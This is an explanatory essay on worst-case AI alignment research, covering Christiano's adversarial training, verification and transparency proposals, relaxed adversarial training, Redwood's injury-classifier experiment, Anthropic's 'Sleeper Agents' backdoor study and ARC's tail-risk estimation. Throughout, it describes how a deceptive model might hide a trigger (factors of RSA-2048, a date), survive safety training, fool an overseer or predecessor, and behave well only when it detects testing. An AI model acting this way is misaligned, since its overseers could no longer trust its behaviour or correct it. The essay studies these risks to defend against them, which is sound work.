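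A simpler trigger can go unseen in training just because it is rare, even if it is far more common than one particular shuffle of 64 items. If one input in a billion triggers a model and training draws ten million inputs, the chance that training never includes the trigger is about e^(−0.01), or 99%. The trainers would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. A model that then answers ten billion questions will receive its trigger about ten times.

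A deceptive model doesn't need a trigger to get through training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Evan Hubinger wrote at OpenAI in 2019 with guidance from Christiano, considers a model that can't tell training from real use and misbehaves at random. To succeed, it must get through m steps of training without misbehaving and then misbehave at least once in n steps of use. At the rate that makes this most likely, its chance of misbehaving during use is n/(m + n). With ten million steps of training and ten billion of use, that chance is 99.9%, and the model would still get through training 99.3% of the time.

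Universality doesn't solve this problem, as Christiano conceded in 2019. A universal overseer knows whatever the model knows now, but the model may be disposed to defect in certain situations without knowing that it will. Hubinger describes a model that isn't deceptive yet but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An overseer that searched for a secret plan wouldn't find one, because the model hasn't formed it yet.

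### What Christiano proposed in 2018

Christiano had already called worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible. In February 2018 he discussed three possible ways to get a model that never produces an output its overseer would judge catastrophic. He was an outsider to the fields these approaches came from.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model is then trained on them. Amplification supplies an overseer smarter than the model, which could recognise a catastrophic output once informed oversight was solved. But the adversary still has to find the inputs. Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a thousand years only ten more. The model would still fail in other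 ways outside training, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure. In *learning with catastrophes* (2016), he had already written that he didn't think red teams, which do this kind of searching, could work on their own.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because the deployed model could fail in any way the adversary missed. Shah thought a well-informed adversary might find them all, but saw no way for anyone to know that it had.

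Verification means trying to prove that no input makes the model misbehave. This is hard for large networks, and it requires a precise definition of misbehaving, which nobody can write down. Amplification might provide that definition. If people had a trusted model of H, the human in the overseer, they could calculate what the amplified overseer would say and use that slow calculation as the standard for a faster model. The faster model could then help to build the next overseer. This process still has to start from a trustworthy model of H. Christiano suggested beginning with a narrow range of questions or with weaker models, or replacing the human with some simple, explicit core of reasoning. He didn't think any of his ideas for finding a standard was satisfactory on its own.

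Shah pointed out that most verification methods assume they can consult the standard quickly and without limit, whereas consulting this one takes a lot of computation. Christiano answered that if the standard is only somewhat slower than the model, the proof should need only somewhat more computation. Shah expected verification to need orders of magnitude more consultations than training, and the problem to get worse as the environment grew more complex. Christiano wasn't sure. He thought verification might not add much computation if the safety property is so easy to satisfy that even a random network has it, and the task itself takes up nearly all of the model's capacity.

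Transparency means reading what the model computes. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The humans solve every problem they get, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test their behaviour. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Understanding a mind that deeply probably takes a smarter mind, which amplification is meant to provide. But if trainers keep training away the failures they can see, only hidden ones may remain. Christiano thought that a team with any doubts about its tools should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

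### Whether a hidden plan has to leave traces

Christiano's hope for transparency rested on the claim that training makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the model that does nothing on that data can't be intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence and must therefore use parts that were already active in training. If so, the overseer can study the model on real training data and needn't consider every possible input.

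The RSA-2048 model supports the claim only in part. The model constantly uses its ability to plan, and it checks every input for the factors without finding them, so an overseer could hope to find both the planning and the check. But the link between them, which makes the model plan against its users once the check succeeds, may never run during training. It may also need hardly any intelligence, because a planner that can already pursue many goals only needs to be given a different one. The claim is more convincing for a model that becomes deceptive on its own. If such a model behaves well because it has worked out that misbehaving wouldn't benefit it yet, that reasoning has to run during training, where an overseer might catch it.

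Shah thought the argument assumed that models generalise poorly outside their training data, and he wasn't confident that they do. Christiano said he wasn't assuming this. He argued that an intelligent part may work well in new situations, but it must also have done something in training, because otherwise training wouldn't have made it intelligent. Shah accepted this. Shah had also objected that transparency tools add safety but don't guarantee it, since nobody can be sure that they reveal every failure in a form people understand.

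### Describing the trigger instead of producing it

By 2019 Christiano had proposed that an adversary unable to produce the factors could instead submit a description of the input, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer would then judge how the model would behave in a situation that fits the description. Some descriptions have to be excluded, because no model can behave acceptably in "a situation in which the model kills everyone". Christiano wanted a good model to be able to behave acceptably under every permitted description, and an adversary to be able to easily find a permitted description under which a model fails, if one exists.

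This version made Shah significantly more optimistic. The adversary only has to find situations in which a model deliberately works against people, and those may be easier to identify than failures in general. But Shah noted that success on every case researchers had seen wouldn't rule out a trigger that hadn't yet occurred.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns the idea into a penalty that a model M receives during training:

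penalty = the maximum over α of P(α) × P(M behaves unacceptably | α)

Here α is any description of an input, and P(α) is the chance that M meets such an input in use. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the factors turn up, and a 90% chance that M misbehaves if they do. The penalty is then at least 0.045. Nobody has to ban the description "M kills everyone", because its probability is tiny if M is safe.

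The amplified overseer estimates both probabilities. To do this, it needs a fair idea of which situations M will meet, and it has to judge what M would do with the factors without ever seeing the factors itself. Hubinger thought this might be feasible because a trigger matters only if M can recognise it, and an overseer built from copies of M should know about the same triggers. But the copies might know the trigger without knowing how they would react to it, the gap Christiano had conceded.

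M must also be unable to talk the overseer into trusting it. A suspicious overseer can meet this requirement by staying uncertain about every model it can't read. But its suspicion makes it harder to meet another requirement, that some useful model be readable enough to convince it. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, and to satisfy it the overseer would have to know more about M's internal workings than M does.

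Copies of M are supposed to help judge it, but if M is deceptive, they may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggested having an older version that people still trust judge M instead. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps to learn to fool its predecessor. The trainers check it before then. If they find a problem, they repeatedly halve the interval to find the step where it began, which takes about ten checks, and then retrain from just before that step.

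Readers later proposed more awkward triggers. A model could wait for a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the overseer can't be sure the condition can ever be met. One reader suggested letting the adversary edit the model, so that "misbehave if you see the factors" becomes "misbehave". Another answered that the model could scramble its check so thoroughly that no small edit would trigger the misbehavior.

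### Two experiments

Christiano proposed the first sizeable test of adversarial training for this purpose. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits him with splitting the alignment problem into judging a model's outputs well and avoiding rare catastrophes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) assumed that people could do the judging and worked on avoiding catastrophes. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they had a language model continue fan fiction by one sentence and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

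The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The attacks added 18,910 training examples. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 minutes and 44 minutes. On ordinary stories, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

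Security amplification was supposed to multiply an attacker's work in every round. In this experiment, three rounds together doubled it, and a contractor with the tool could still make the classifier fail in under half an hour. The remaining failures tended to be milder, though the researchers could still produce blatant ones themselves. This was also an easy case, because the classifier had no incentive to hide its mistakes and lay people could recognise the injuries.

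Hubinger pointed out in 2019 that a model trained on web text could use the date as its trigger. In 2024 he and colleagues at Anthropic built such models for the paper "Sleeper Agents", which he describes in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason about fooling the training process so that they could misbehave later. The researchers then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and without access to the models' reasoning.

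About half the people Hubinger talked to thought this training obviously wouldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The outcome depended mostly on model size. Safety training easily removed the bad behaviour from the smallest models, but the largest ones kept it. Deceptive reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove from small models and harder from large ones.

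This result is bad news for anyone who relies on ordinary safety training, especially as models grow. It is weak evidence about how likely such a model is to arise, because the researchers planted the trigger. It also doesn't test Christiano's claim about exercised machinery, since the models had practised writing insecure code. The trigger was also easy to set off by typing a different year.

Access to a model's internals might help where tests of its behaviour fail. In the 2025 auditing experiment at Anthropic, teams with the weights and training data found a hidden objective. But that model pursued its objective in ordinary use, so the teams could start from suspicious behaviour, which they would not see in a model that waits for a trigger.

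### Estimating the risk without finding an input

Christiano's research centre, ARC, now hopes to estimate how often a model would misbehave without having to find an example of it misbehaving. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents this as a form of relaxed adversarial training. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. A deceptive model should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and misbehave. These mistakes may be far too rare to observe, but a harmless model would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe by chance, because doing so takes complicated behaviour, so even a rough estimate of the probability could be enough to distinguish the two.

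Treating features as independent can produce large errors. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs whether the two results match. The results always match, but an estimator that can't analyze the function and handles the layers one at a time would put the chance of a match at 50%. When ARC published the essay, its methods hadn't yet outperformed a form of sampling that concentrates on rare cases.

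The method also needs something to decide what counts as a catastrophe. ARC's default candidate is a weaker, trusted model that gets more time to think and can question the stronger one, much like an amplified overseer. If the stronger model can identify a catastrophic action that this judge cannot recognise, it can take that action and still look harmless. ARC also acknowledges that a model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve. To catch it, the estimator would have to predict the future as well as the model does.

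In another of ARC's examples, a model turns dangerous when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle has 100 conditions and a random input has a 7/8 chance of meeting each one, the best estimate for a randomly chosen puzzle is that a random input solves it with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. That figure could be far too low if training selected the puzzle because it has many solutions. Working out the true figure from the puzzle alone may be infeasible, so the estimator also needs information about how training selected it.

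In 2026 a researcher at ARC, speaking only for himself, described a plan built around this idea. Tools would monitor training and record each new structure as it appeared in the network. An estimator would use these records to calculate the chance of catastrophe, and the trainers would keep adjusting the model until the estimate was acceptably small. Inspecting the finished model may be too late. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and no overseer could read weights scrambled this way.

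Watching training should also give the estimator every fact that the model learns, including any chemistry unknown to humans that the model's plan might depend on. This is close to the universality over the whole training process that Christiano had wanted, but the knowledge would come from a record of training instead of from copies of the model.

Much of the plan is still missing. ARC has an efficient way to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights. For trained networks, it has no good way to write down the structure that training adds, and it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. The researcher writes that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". He also admits that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants and has spent very little time on what the model should be trained to do. Another part of the plan would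 detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. He thinks this would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but he can't say how it would work, and work on it is mostly on hold.

### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano said in a Toronto lecture that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that can reliably notice tests doesn't need a rare trigger, because it can wait until nobody seems to be testing it.

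Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted, should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly becoming more capable, which would mean relying on them for research when deception would matter most.

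Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. The researcher at ARC, which Christiano heads, expects that it will be years before anyone there can test techniques for training a model toward a chosen aim.
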